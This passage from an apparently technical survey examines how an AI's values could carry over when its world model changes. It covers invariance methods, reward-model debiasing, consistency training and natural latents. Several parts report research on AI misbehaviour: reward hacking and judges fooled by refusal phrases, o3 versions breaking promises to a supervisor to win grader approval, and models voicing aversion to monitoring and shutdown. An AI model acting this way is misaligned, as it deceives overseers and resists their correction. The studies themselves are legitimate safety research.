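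On the coloured digits, which Arjovsky and colleagues had designed to show IRM's advantage, the two methods scored 52.0% and 51.8%, averaged over the choice of test environment. IRM scored higher, 70.2% to 58.5%, only when the researchers tuned both methods on data from the test environment. That kind of tuning isn't possible for a value update, because it would require judgments made under a world model that doesn't exist yet.

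The benchmarks contain only images and don't show that IRM would do badly on values. But they leave IRM without a record of success elsewhere, which would have been the easiest argument for using it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every such method assumes some invariance that its users can't test in advance.

### Who divides the data

All these results assume that somebody has already sorted the data into environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that this step is unavoidable unless the learner has other information or makes further assumptions. They show it with two yes-or-no features and a label:

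- In the first process, X1 is the stable feature and matches the label 75% of the time. X2 matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- In the second process, X2 is the stable feature and matches the label 85% of the time. X1 matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

With equal amounts of data from the two environments, both processes produce the same pooled dataset. Both features match the label in 63.75% of cases, only X1 in 11.25%, only X2 in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. No algorithm given only the pooled data can identify the stable feature. Lin and colleagues prove that for every dataset of this general kind, another process with a different stable feature could have produced the same data.

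Some methods nevertheless infer the environments. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) first train an ordinary network, then split the data into the two parts between which the network's predictions are least consistent. They use these parts as the environments for IRM or a similar method. If the first network has learned only colour, the split separates digits whose colour matches their label from those whose colour doesn't, which is ideal for learning to ignore colour. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on what the first network has learned.

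Lin and colleagues then made colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one. Training with the inferred environments now gave 17.8% test accuracy, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training and 84.7% for IRM with the correct division. The method treats whatever a network learns first as spurious. This would be a strange assumption for values, since the features that best predict people's judgments are often the ones they care about.

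Side information, such as the time or place of each example, can replace a ready-made division of the data if it meets two conditions. It must not help predict the label once the stable features are known, and for every unstable feature, some division based on the side information must reveal that the feature is unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary for their method and, with a few further assumptions, sufficient. They tested it on photographs of faces, where the network had to detect smiles without relying on gender. With one extra annotation per photograph, the worst accuracy in any test environment was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. With seven annotations it was 67.3%, while IRM, using gender to divide the data, reached 75.0%.

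An agent could record which world model it was using when it collected each judgment, and use that as side information. The first condition fails if the owner's values changed between judgments. Suppose she used to want sweet apples and now wants sour ones. Sweetness predicts her approval in the first period and her disapproval in the second, so IRM would discard it as spurious, even though it is what she cares about.

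How a designer divides the data into environments can also decide a moral question. Suppose a designer collects judgments of meals and treats vegetarians and meat-eaters as two environments. Whether a meal contains meat affects approval differently in the two groups, so IRM drops that feature, and meat no longer counts for or against a meal. If the designer instead divides the same judgments by city, and each city has the same share of vegetarians, IRM keeps the feature.

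### Work since 2025

Recent research has mostly confirmed these limits rather than removed them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments don't vary the right factors. In a value update, this error would add a false goal. *DivIL* (2025) identifies the opposite error, "over-invariance", in which a penalty applied to a few environments also suppresses stable features. A value update with this error would delete a true goal.

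Other work changes the penalty or the source of the environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) measures variation in a new way but builds on Lin and colleagues' method of inferring environments, so it still needs suitable side information when the data are not already divided into environments. Cheng et al. (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, write their own environments as sets of problems that share the same logic, because ordinary collections of reasoning problems are not divided this way.

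Cheng et al. also describe V-REx, which penalises differences in error between environments, as more stable in practice than IRM's penalty. In the tidying example, however, V-REx would wrongly favour the pooled rule, which relies on the app, because its errors are nearly equal (0.92 and 0.96), while the rule that uses only tidiness has errors of 10 and 20.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) still defends the idea behind IRM and connects it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same under all "admissible transformations". Each environment serves as one such transformation. Nozick thought that people could learn which transformations are admissible only through scientific investigation, revising their lists of transformations and facts together. Lopez-Paz accepts that the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments remains a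 central obstacle, and he calls the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "limited". He attributes part of the failure to the labels, because a single number or category gives a learner very little information about which of many possible mechanisms produced it. He notes that language models instead produce long and richly structured outputs.

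## Experiments with invariance penalties in language models and reward models

Researchers can easily give a language model many environments by presenting the same request in different ways. Wang and colleagues treat each presentation as an environment. They found that an ordinary penalty for inconsistency can make a model worse, and they proposed a fix.

### How a penalty can favour worse answers

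In these experiments, prompts with the same underlying intent form a group. Some prompts in each group have a format, such as multiple choice, that lets a program check the answer. The others are open-ended, so another language model has to judge the answers, and the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The ordinary penalty here is V-REx. Let Rₐ be the average error, or *risk*, on checkable prompts and Rₒ the risk on open-ended ones. With these two environments, V-REx minimises

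½(Rₐ + Rₒ) + (λ/4)(Rₐ − Rₒ)².

Suppose Rₐ is 0.1, Rₒ is 0.6 and λ is 4. The total is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. If the model gets worse at checkable prompts, raising Rₐ to 0.3, and stays the same at open-ended ones, the total falls to 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54, so training favors the change.

In general, a small increase in Rₐ changes the total at the rate ½ − (λ/2)(Rₒ − Rₐ), which is negative once λ exceeds 1/(Rₒ − Rₐ), or 2 in the example. Wang and colleagues prove that above this threshold, some small change to the network's weights makes the checkable answers worse, leaves the open-ended risk unchanged and still lowers the total. The proof assumes that the gradients of the two risks with respect to the weights aren't parallel. Training could make such a change, but the theorem doesn't show that it will, since improving the open-ended answers also lowers the total.

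Their repair, *Anchor Invariance Regularization* (AIR), designates the checkable prompts as a trusted *anchor*. The penalty is still the squared difference between the risks, but training treats Rₐ as a constant when it works out how to reduce that difference. The gradient of the penalty is then

2(Rₒ − Rₐ)∇Rₒ,

where ∇Rₒ is the direction in which changing the weights raises Rₒ fastest. The corresponding term for Rₐ is gone, so the penalty no longer pushes the anchor's performance down directly. The anchor can still change, because both kinds of prompt use the same weights.

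AIR pushes the scores of open-ended answers up when they are below the anchor and down when they are above it. Wang and colleagues want the downward push because they treat unusually high open-ended scores as a sign that the model has fooled the judge. But if the open-ended answers really are better, the penalty makes them worse.

### What the anchor changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight language model, on a mixture of safety, moral and mathematics prompts. The safety prompts were harmful requests, with adversarial wording in the open-ended versions. The moral prompts paired clear-cut scenarios with dilemmas that called for a justified answer, and the mathematics prompts were school problems. The researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average.

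The main measure is *group accuracy*, the share of groups in which the model answers every prompt correctly. The "new" prompts below came from different generating models and prompt-writing procedures.

| Group accuracy (%) | GRPO alone | GRPO with V-REx | GRPO with AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, familiar prompts | 71.15 | 35.40 | 84.62 |
| Moral reasoning, familiar prompts | 34.31 | 7.15 | 59.85 |
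| Mathematics, familiar prompts | 64.60 | 60.71 | 63.72 |
| Safety, new prompts | 13.73 | 8.82 | 60.78 |
| Moral reasoning, new prompts | 14.71 | 3.68 | 47.79 |
| Mathematics, new prompts | 40.71 | 42.48 | 61.06 |

AIR raised average group accuracy on new prompts from 23.05% to 56.54%, a gain of 33.49 percentage points. The gain on familiar prompts was 12.71 points. With a second training method, GSPO, average group accuracy on new prompts rose from 30.22% to 54.77%, although it fell slightly on mathematics.

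V-REx did the most damage in safety and moral reasoning. In mathematics, programs can check most answers, so the gap in reliability that causes the damage is small. This pattern fits the gradient argument, but the figures combine anchors with open-ended prompts, so they aren't direct evidence that the anchors got worse.

Group accuracy is also a strict measure. A model that gets 85% of single prompts right, with independent errors, would get all eight prompts in a group right only 27% of the time, even if wording didn't affect its accuracy. AIR also raised accuracy on single new prompts, from 72.67% to 85.81%, so part of the gain in group accuracy comes from making fewer mistakes overall.

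A stress test gives clearer evidence for the anchor. Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended safety answers with a crude rule that gave full marks for phrases such as "I am sorry". The model trained with GRPO alone soon scored nearly perfectly under this rule, while a stricter judge rated its answers unsafe. With AIR added, the model also scored highly under the rule, but the stricter judge rated its answers safer than before.

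For a value update, the anchor might be situations that people have already judged under M0, and the open-ended prompts might be new situations described in M1. AIR would then discourage an agent from revising its old, well-supported judgments merely to agree with its guesses about the new ones. The designer would still have to decide which old and new situations share an intent, as Wang and colleagues did in building their groups. In their moral groups, a clear-cut scenario and a dilemma may call for different answers, so this decision involves more than wording.

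### A model as its own anchor

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that adding unrelated, emotionally charged images and stories to moral questions shifted language models' judgments by 30% or more in some cases, even when the right answer was obvious. Psychologists have found similar effects in people from background noise and the smell of cinnamon rolls.

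At Google DeepMind, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to ignore irrelevant cues without telling them the right answer. They paired a plain prompt with a "wrapped" version that added a cue, such as a user's mistaken opinion or some adversarial wording. They then used two methods:

- *Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) records the model's answer to the plain prompt and trains it to give that answer to the wrapped one.
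- *Activation consistency training* (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the plain prompt, over the text with which both prompts end.

Like AIR, both methods hold one side fixed. But their anchor is whatever the model did before training, which nobody need have checked.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT cut the success rate of adversarial prompts in one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. ACT caused fewer of these refusals but gave weaker protection against adversarial prompts. Averaged over two benchmarks of each kind, adversarial prompts succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT, while the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests after BCT and 88.3% after ACT.

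BCT and ACT also changed the network differently. In a test on a smaller model, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely improved the match between outputs, which BCT is designed to improve. A designer therefore can't conclude that an AI represents two cases alike just because it gives them the same verdict.

Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods can make a model consistently unsafe. To prevent this, they trained only on adversarial examples where the model refused the plain request and complied with the wrapped one. An agent that used its verdicts under M0 as targets for M1 would need a similar filter, or it would keep its old mistakes, as the kitchen robot does when it goes on banning blue cheese. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. The user's beliefs, for example, are irrelevant to arithmetic but can matter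 a great deal in a question about whether someone lied.

### Who chooses what a reward model ignores

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones. If people tend to choose longer or more flattering answers, the reward model may learn to give higher scores for length and flattery, and the language model will learn to write that way. Several recent methods are meant to prevent this, and they differ most in who decides which features the reward model should ignore.

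*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which researchers name a feature that the reward model should ignore, such as length. They sort answers into bins by that feature and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between bins. The paper tests this on flattery, using a dataset built so that the phrase "Yes, you are right" opened the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. For 92.67% of test prompts, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. The penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and a version that applied the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%.

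A small calculation suggests why the separate comparison helps. Suppose a perfect reward model gives 1 to every preferred answer and 0 to every rejected one. If 80% of answers with the phrase are preferred, and 20% of answers without it are, the two groups average 0.8 and 0.2 even though the model ignores the phrase. The simple penalty penalizes this perfect model, and the separate comparison does not. However, on film reviews that mentioned a chosen topic, such as acting, the separate comparison cut average classification accuracy from about 74% to 58%, although on restaurant reviews it raised accuracy to between 97% and 99%.

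The same paper aims to recover the "true" causes of people's preferences, but defines "true" in a footnote as what the user believes is true. The choice of which feature to ignore depends on the user's belief.

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model which qualities should determine an answer's score, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any remaining differences, such as length or style, should not affect the score.

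With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.22% to 87.84%. The method didn't require a list of features to ignore, but the reward model's accuracy still dropped by about a fifth when the test prompts and answers were changed in ways meant to preserve their meaning. Srivastava and colleagues also tried treating paraphrased answers as ties, and they note that a paraphrase can accidentally change something that matters.

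*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without anyone naming the features to ignore. The network splits its representation of an answer into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training changes the representation until the predictor fails. When the researchers added a stock opening phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", to most of the preferred answers in training, the new model's accuracy on a test set containing the phrase was 1.7 points lower than after training on unmodified data, compared with a drop of 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model.

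The objective doesn't guarantee this good result. The stock phrase helps predict people's preferences in the training data, so removing predictive information from the unused part would, if anything, push the phrase into the part that determines the score. A separate penalty limits how much information that part can hold. This may be what keeps the phrase out, but it could equally remove a rare feature that people care about. Without assumptions of this kind, preference data from a single source isn't enough to identify the stable features, for the reason Lin and colleagues gave in their analysis of invariant risk minimization.

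Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, return the choice to the researchers. They alter a preferred answer in ways that supposedly don't affect its quality, then train the language model directly on the original and the altered version as a tie. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the two, the loss is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

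The loss is smallest when m is zero, and the strength of the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2). A tie with m = 2 therefore produces a correction more than seven times as strong as one with m = 0.2, and a tie that the model already scores equally produces none. For this reason, Moya and colleagues pick the ties with the largest score differences.

In one test, a small language model recommended hotels whose quality depended on price, distance, star rating and a random term. Seven other details, such as the building's age, were positively correlated with quality in the training data but negatively correlated with it in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time after training with 500 selected ties, and 74.6% of the time after training with 500 random ties. In a similar test where safe answers usually contained more emojis, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

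Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties, which is the hard part for values. A traveller who dislikes old buildings would not regard two hotels of different ages as tied. Labelling two diamonds made of different carbon isotopes as tied would raise the same problem.

### Changing what a model believes

All these methods vary the wording or style of a text without changing what the model believes about the world. They can make an AI's judgments less sensitive to how someone describes a situation, but they don't test what happens to its values when its beliefs about what exists change.

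Researchers can change some of a model's beliefs by *synthetic document finetuning*. They write many articles, reports and other texts that take a claim for granted, then train the model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that this often but not always produces beliefs that behave like genuine knowledge. According to the paper's appendix, documents work best when they agree with one another and state the claim directly. Realism matters much less, and the apparent credibility of the source makes little difference.

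In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used the technique to investigate models' goals. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They gave one copy documents implying that the *grader*, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and gave the other copy documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

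Changing a model's beliefs about what its grader rewards can help distinguish the goal of keeping promises from the goal of winning the grader's approval, which usually lead to the same behaviour. A model that aims to keep its promises should behave the same way whatever it believes about the grader (invariance), while one that aims for approval should change its behaviour in step with those beliefs (equivariance). A late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version was much closer to equivariance, so its behaviour could have changed this much without any change in its values.

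The early version's results are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient to the model. If so, the documents changed more than the belief they were meant to change, and a value update tested in this way would have the same problem.

Other experiments show that such text can alter a model's values or behaviour without recommending any change. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed, but didn't demonstrate, the AI model Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the documents, although the researchers call the work preliminary. Chua and colleagues trained models on text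 claiming that they were conscious. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), the models then expressed an aversion to monitoring, sadness about being shut down and a wish for lasting memory, none of which appeared explicitly in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two open-weight models.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The shift in their answers shrank as the questions moved further from the training topics, but it still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. Because the training text stated political views outright, the experiment doesn't show how a purely factual discovery would affect a model's values.

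Chua and colleagues' experiment comes closest to an ontological crisis, because it changes what kind of thing the model says it is. But it has no standard for deciding which new preferences reasonably extend the old ones and which are accidents of training. De Blanc's map or Karni and Vierø's axioms would supply a partial standard, but no published experiment appears to have applied either to a language model.

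Researchers could use synthetic documents to run such an experiment. They could convince a model that a familiar material is really two different substances, then measure how it trades one off against the other and whether its other preferences persist. To test path independence directly, they could also teach two copies of the model the same pair of discoveries in opposite orders and compare the results. Replacing an ontology would be harder to test, because implanted beliefs tend to be brittle when they contradict basic knowledge about the world, and a new ontology without atoms would contradict much of it.

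## Concepts that any accurate world model can recover

The methods described so far require someone to choose a symmetry, an anchor or a set of environments in advance. John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, instead ask which concepts in one model are sure to have a counterpart in any other model that predicts equally well. If a goal used only such concepts, an agent could restate it in any such model.

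Two models can make exactly the same predictions and work completely differently inside, a difficulty the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Yet in practice, different models' concepts often match. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concept already, and engineers can often merge different neural networks. The networks are weaker evidence, because most of them learn from similar human-made data. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions that guarantee a match.

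### Mediation and redundancy

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that isn't itself among them. Suppose M0 and M1 make the same predictions about two observables, X1 and X2, and explain them with latents Λ0 and Λ1. Wentworth and Lorell use two conditions:

- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent, X1 carries no further information about X2. The unknown bias of a die mediates between two sets of rolls.
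- *Redundancy*: each observable alone is enough to work out the latent. Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame may reveal the bicycle's colour.

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk barely helps predict the state of a distant one.

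Their first theorem is that any mediating latent determines any redundant latent. The proof is short in the exact case. If Λ0 is redundant, we can calculate it from X1 or from X2, and the two answers always agree. If Λ1 mediates, then X1 and X2 are independent once we fix the value of Λ1, so the two answers are independent too. Two independent quantities can only be sure to agree if neither varies. So each value of Λ1 allows just one value of Λ0, which makes Λ0 a function of Λ1.

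The second theorem gives the condition under which translation is guaranteed. If both latents mediate, then Λ0 is a function of Λ1, whatever latent M1 uses, if and only if Λ0 is a natural latent. The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, M1 might use X1 itself as its latent, since X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. The guarantee must cover this case, so Λ0 must be a function of X1 and, by the same argument, of X2, which makes it redundant. The assumption that Λ0 mediates is also necessary, because a constant translates into every model but contains no information.

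The gas example shows how this could help de Blanc's agent, whose temperature goal was defined in terms of atoms that its quantum model doesn't include. If the quantum model correctly explains why distant chunks of a warm gas resemble each other, its explanation must determine the temperature, whether or not it includes atoms. There is no such guarantee for a goal about the position of one particular atom, because that position can't be inferred from the rest of the gas.

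### From concepts to utilities

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems are about concepts and don't mention utility, but they are easy to connect to values. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that people's values take latent variables in their world models as inputs, rather than the low-level state of the universe. *The Plan*, an account of the wider research programme, describes one possible use, which is to search an AI's internal concepts for a good target and then point the AI's planning at it.

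Suppose the old utility is a function u of a natural latent Λ0, and g is the function that turns Λ1 into Λ0. The value update is then

U1 = u∘g.

Here g serves as the translation map φ, but only for the concepts that the goal uses. The agent can calculate g for any value of Λ1 by using M1 to generate an example of X1, then working out Λ0 from that example as it always did.

In the exact case, this update is path-independent because the goal still refers to the same function of X1, no matter how many models the agent passes through or in what order it makes its discoveries. The apple-sorting robot went wrong because each new model dropped a feature that its goal depended on.

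Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow errors, measured in bits. If the mediation error is ε and the redundancy error is δ, then knowing Λ1 leaves at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about Λ0.

They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is approximately redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and the average uncertainty about the first median, given the second batch, is 0.058 bits. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first median,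 and the actual amount is about 0.04 bits.

Suppose Carol's goal was for most of the first 1,000 flips to be heads, and her new model contains only the coin's bias. An uncertainty of 0.12 bits means her best guess about whether she succeeded is wrong at most 6% of the time on average. The actual error rate is about 1.3%.

A small average error in bits can hide a serious mistake, though. A concept that completely misses a one-in-a-thousand event has an error of only about 0.011 bits, and that event might be a patient's death. The averages also use the probabilities the agent had before it started pursuing its goal, and its actions may make the rare event common.

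### When the predictions differ

Wentworth and Lorell point out that M0 and M1 need to agree only about the observables X1 and X2. This matters because an agent usually replaces its model when the old one made worse predictions, so the two models will usually disagree about something. Newton's and Einstein's theories give almost the same predictions for falling apples, and a scientist who wants a concept to outlast the current theory can build it from the cases that the theory already predicts well. For temperature, this would mean using warm gases and not crystals near absolute zero, where the two definitions disagree.

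The theorem can fail when two agents' predictions are only almost the same. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A channel takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is nearly certain that the channel copies its input, and another is nearly certain that it outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits, which is tiny for a system of two million bits. Yet the first agent's natural latent is the whole message, and the second agent's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions for a natural latent with errors of around a billionth of a bit. A goal about the content of the message therefore has nothing to refer to in the second agent's latent.

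One possible reply is that 50 bits isn't a small disagreement, since the two agents believe quite different things, and that some other measure of distance would show this. A commenter doubted that the result was undesirable, because a single decisive experiment ought to be able to change how scientists divide up their subject. Another commenter thought that a realistic agent would keep two separate hypotheses about the channel, each with its own concepts, instead of looking for one latent to cover both. The disagreement could also end after one message, because if the first transmitted message arrives intact, the evidence for copying is so strong that both agents will agree from then on.

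Wentworth and Lorell added a partial fix. They build a latent by resampling each observable given all the others, and prove that if two distributions are close, the latents built this way are close too. They call the bound mediocre because it gets worse as the number of variables grows. In the comments on the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they also mention a version that tolerates approximate agreement. It is based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis. They concede that the problem remains for the ordinary version.

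### How to divide the observables

Both agents must also split the observables in the same way, because the split can decide which concept is natural. Suppose a camera takes a photograph in each of two rooms on each of two days. Every photograph shows the colour of the room's walls and, through the window, the day's weather. If an agent splits the photographs by room, the natural latent is the weather on the two days. If it splits them by day, the natural latent is the colour of the walls in the two rooms. Both are exact natural latents. A model that explains only what the rooms have in common doesn't need to represent wall colours, so a goal about wall colours has no guaranteed translation into it. Someone has to choose the split, just as someone has to choose the environments for invariant risk minimization.

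A natural latent is a function of either X1 or X2, so a goal about it is in effect a goal about observables. If X1 and X2 are the agent's percepts, such as images from two cameras, de Blanc's objection to goals about percepts applies. Redundancy gives some protection, since tampering with one camera makes the two images inconsistent, but none against an agent that tampers with both. If X1 and X2 are instead parts of the world, such as chunks of gas, then M0 and M1 must already describe those parts in the same terms. A model that replaces atoms with quantum fields might lack those terms.

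### How natural a latent can be

An exact natural latent exists only if the observables always satisfy f1(X1) = f2(X2) and are independent given that shared value. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, a June 2026 post, gives an example in which slight noise eliminates the natural latent. If X1 is a fair coin flip and X2 is a copy of it, the shared bit is a natural latent. If the copy is replaced with a fresh flip 1% of the time, the two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, but only constants can be calculated with certainty from X1 alone and also from X2 alone.

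The sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026), works out how small the errors can be. It defines an observer's *remainder* as the information about the concept that the other observer's data would still add. For any latent Λ and any pair of observables, the two remainders add up to

I(Λ; X1, X2) − I(X1; X2) + I(X1; X2 | Λ),

where I stands for shared information. The first two terms give the information in the concept beyond what the observables share, and the last is the mediation error. For two correlated Gaussian variables with no mediation error, the larger of the two remainders is at least ½·log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This rises towards half a bit as the observables become more alike, then drops to zero when they are identical. If we tolerate some mediation error and try to keep the largest of the three errors small, the best we can do for nearly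 identical observables is about a fifth of a bit.

The post concludes that an AI's version of any shared concept will contain some information that ours lacks, and ours some that the AI's lacks. How much this matters depends on the goal. If two people each flip the same coin many times, pooling their data halves the variance of each person's estimate of the bias, which adds half a bit of information however many flips they made. With 1,000 flips each, the typical error of one person's estimate is at most about 0.016. With a million, it is at most 0.0005. Each person still lacks the half-bit, but it concerns digits that few goals depend on.

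A separate problem, solved only in August 2026, concerns a looser, *stochastic* version of redundancy, which requires only that the second observable add no information about the latent once we know the first. The translation theorem uses the stricter *deterministic* version, in which each observable determines the latent. A commenter on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a 2025 post, illustrated the difference with a bathroom. Suppose the mirror fogs and goose pimples vanish at the same temperature. Anyone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, but they still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one.

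That post claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error, but the proof had a flaw that Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair. A year later, Lorell's *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic* (2026) proved the result with the help of language models and the proof checker Lean. The total deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error. Other people soon cut the constant to 698 and then to 96, and it can't be lower than about 1.95. With a stochastic error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows a deterministic error of almost 1.8 bits, enough to wipe out most simple concepts, while a factor of 96 allows less than 0.1 bits.

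The deterministic latent may also be coarser than the original concept. In the bathroom example, it specifies only whether the room is warm enough to fog the mirror. That is enough to preserve a goal of keeping the mirror clear, but not a goal of keeping the room at 21°C.

### Whether values have this form

None of these results shows that the things people value are natural latents. A commenter on *Natural Latents* objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. Consent is a likely example, since a signed form may look the same whether the patient signed it willingly or under threat.

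Fairness is sometimes not redundant at all. Suppose the goal is equal pay, X1 is one worker's payslip, and X2 is another's. Neither payslip alone shows whether the two workers are paid equally. If X1 is instead the company's payroll and X2 the bank's records of both workers' wages, either one is enough. Whether a value is redundant therefore depends on how someone divides the evidence. Some things people care about, such as a private promise to someone who has since died, leave hardly any evidence.

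A concept that fails the test may still be translatable. Failure means only that some model with the same predictions could lack the concept, and the agent's new model may still contain it. Wentworth and Lorell don't think the theory is ready for use. They have said that anyone trying to apply it directly to language models is probably deeply confused, and that they want to complete the underlying theory of agency first.

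### Values that people stop endorsing

A person may also stop caring about a concept that translates perfectly well. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues in *Which values are stable under ontology* that many human values may not outlast a much better understanding of the world. His first example is a dislike of betting. Decision theorists have proved that agents who don't maximise expected utility will make payments that predictably lose them money. But Ngo sees no principled difference between losing money and spending it on what one values, and someone who turns down a favourable bet may be paying to avoid betting. However, a person who fully grasps that every action under uncertainty is a kind of bet will find this dislike hard to endorse. Ngo thinks much of what people value is like this, because human values grew out of rules of thumb for satisfying innate drives, which evolved as proxies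 for reproductive success, and such rules tend to rest on messy concepts.

One commenter replied that not everything is a bet. Buying groceries has low risk and moderate reward, while betting has high risk and high reward. The boundary is vague, but a person can still dislike things that are clearly bets.

Thane Ruthenis argued that real values always survive a change of ontology. People went on valuing each other after they learned that human beings are made of atoms. A child who looks forward to a cake, then finds that his mother was too busy to bake it, is disappointed, but his values haven't changed. A believer who loses faith in God is either in the same position or finds that he valued something real that came with the belief, such as a sense of purpose. Ruthenis suggested that "values" may by definition be whatever survives such a change.

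Others thought the cake was a poor comparison, because believers hold that God makes other things good, whereas nothing else depends on the cake for its value. One of them described a robot that values only pleasure and learns that nothing in its universe has any experiences. Ruthenis accepted that the universe would then be worthless to the robot and saw no problem for his view. This value update is well defined, since U1 is zero everywhere, but it leaves the robot with no reason to choose one action over another. The definition is also of little use to a designer, who needs to know before the change, not after it, which of an agent's present goals will survive.

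The exchange about happiness is closer to Wentworth and Lorell's work. Ngo suggested that happiness might not make much sense as a concept to someone with a complete understanding of minds. A commenter replied that happiness, unlike the Tooth Fairy, is an "honest ingredient" in useful models of people, and that he didn't want anyone to represent his preferences in a model without it. If happiness is a natural latent, say between a person's expression today and their choices tomorrow, then it can be worked out from any model that fully explains the link between the two. Someone with a complete understanding of minds could therefore recover the concept from their own model, though they wouldn't have to care about it.

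Two agents who share a concept might also extend it in different directions. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo imagines two people who start with nearly the same values, including an objection to coercion. Both come to see the mind as a collection of subagents, in which one part can put heavy pressure on the others, for instance by causing strong guilt. One person decides that only coercion of other people matters and goes on forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that inner coercion is wrong too, and lets her moral side impose its will less often. A natural latent built from how people treat one another would let both recover their original concept of coercion, but it wouldn't determine whether pressure through guilt counts as coercion.

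## Whether choosing a symmetry group presupposes an ontology

Ngo's two people disagree about whether forcing oneself and forcing others are morally alike. A designer who imposes a symmetry on an agent's values has to answer such questions in advance, because choosing a symmetry group means deciding which changes make no difference. The main objection to this approach is that whoever picks the group has already answered the questions that the symmetry was supposed to help answer.

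### Orbits and partitions

In a model with finitely many states, a utility function U is invariant under a group G if U(g(s)) = U(s) for every state s and every g in G. The orbit of s is the set of all states g(s) for g in G, so U is invariant if and only if it is constant on each orbit.

A *partition* divides the states into separate blocks. The orbits of any group form a partition, and every partition comes from some group. Given a partition, the permutations (rearrangements of the states) that keep every state inside its own block form a group. They can turn a state into any other state in its block but no state outside it, so the blocks are the group's orbits. Different groups can have the same orbits, and those groups put the same limits on U. For example, four states have 30 groups of permutations but only 15 partitions. Choosing a group therefore amounts to choosing which states must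 have equal value and which may differ.

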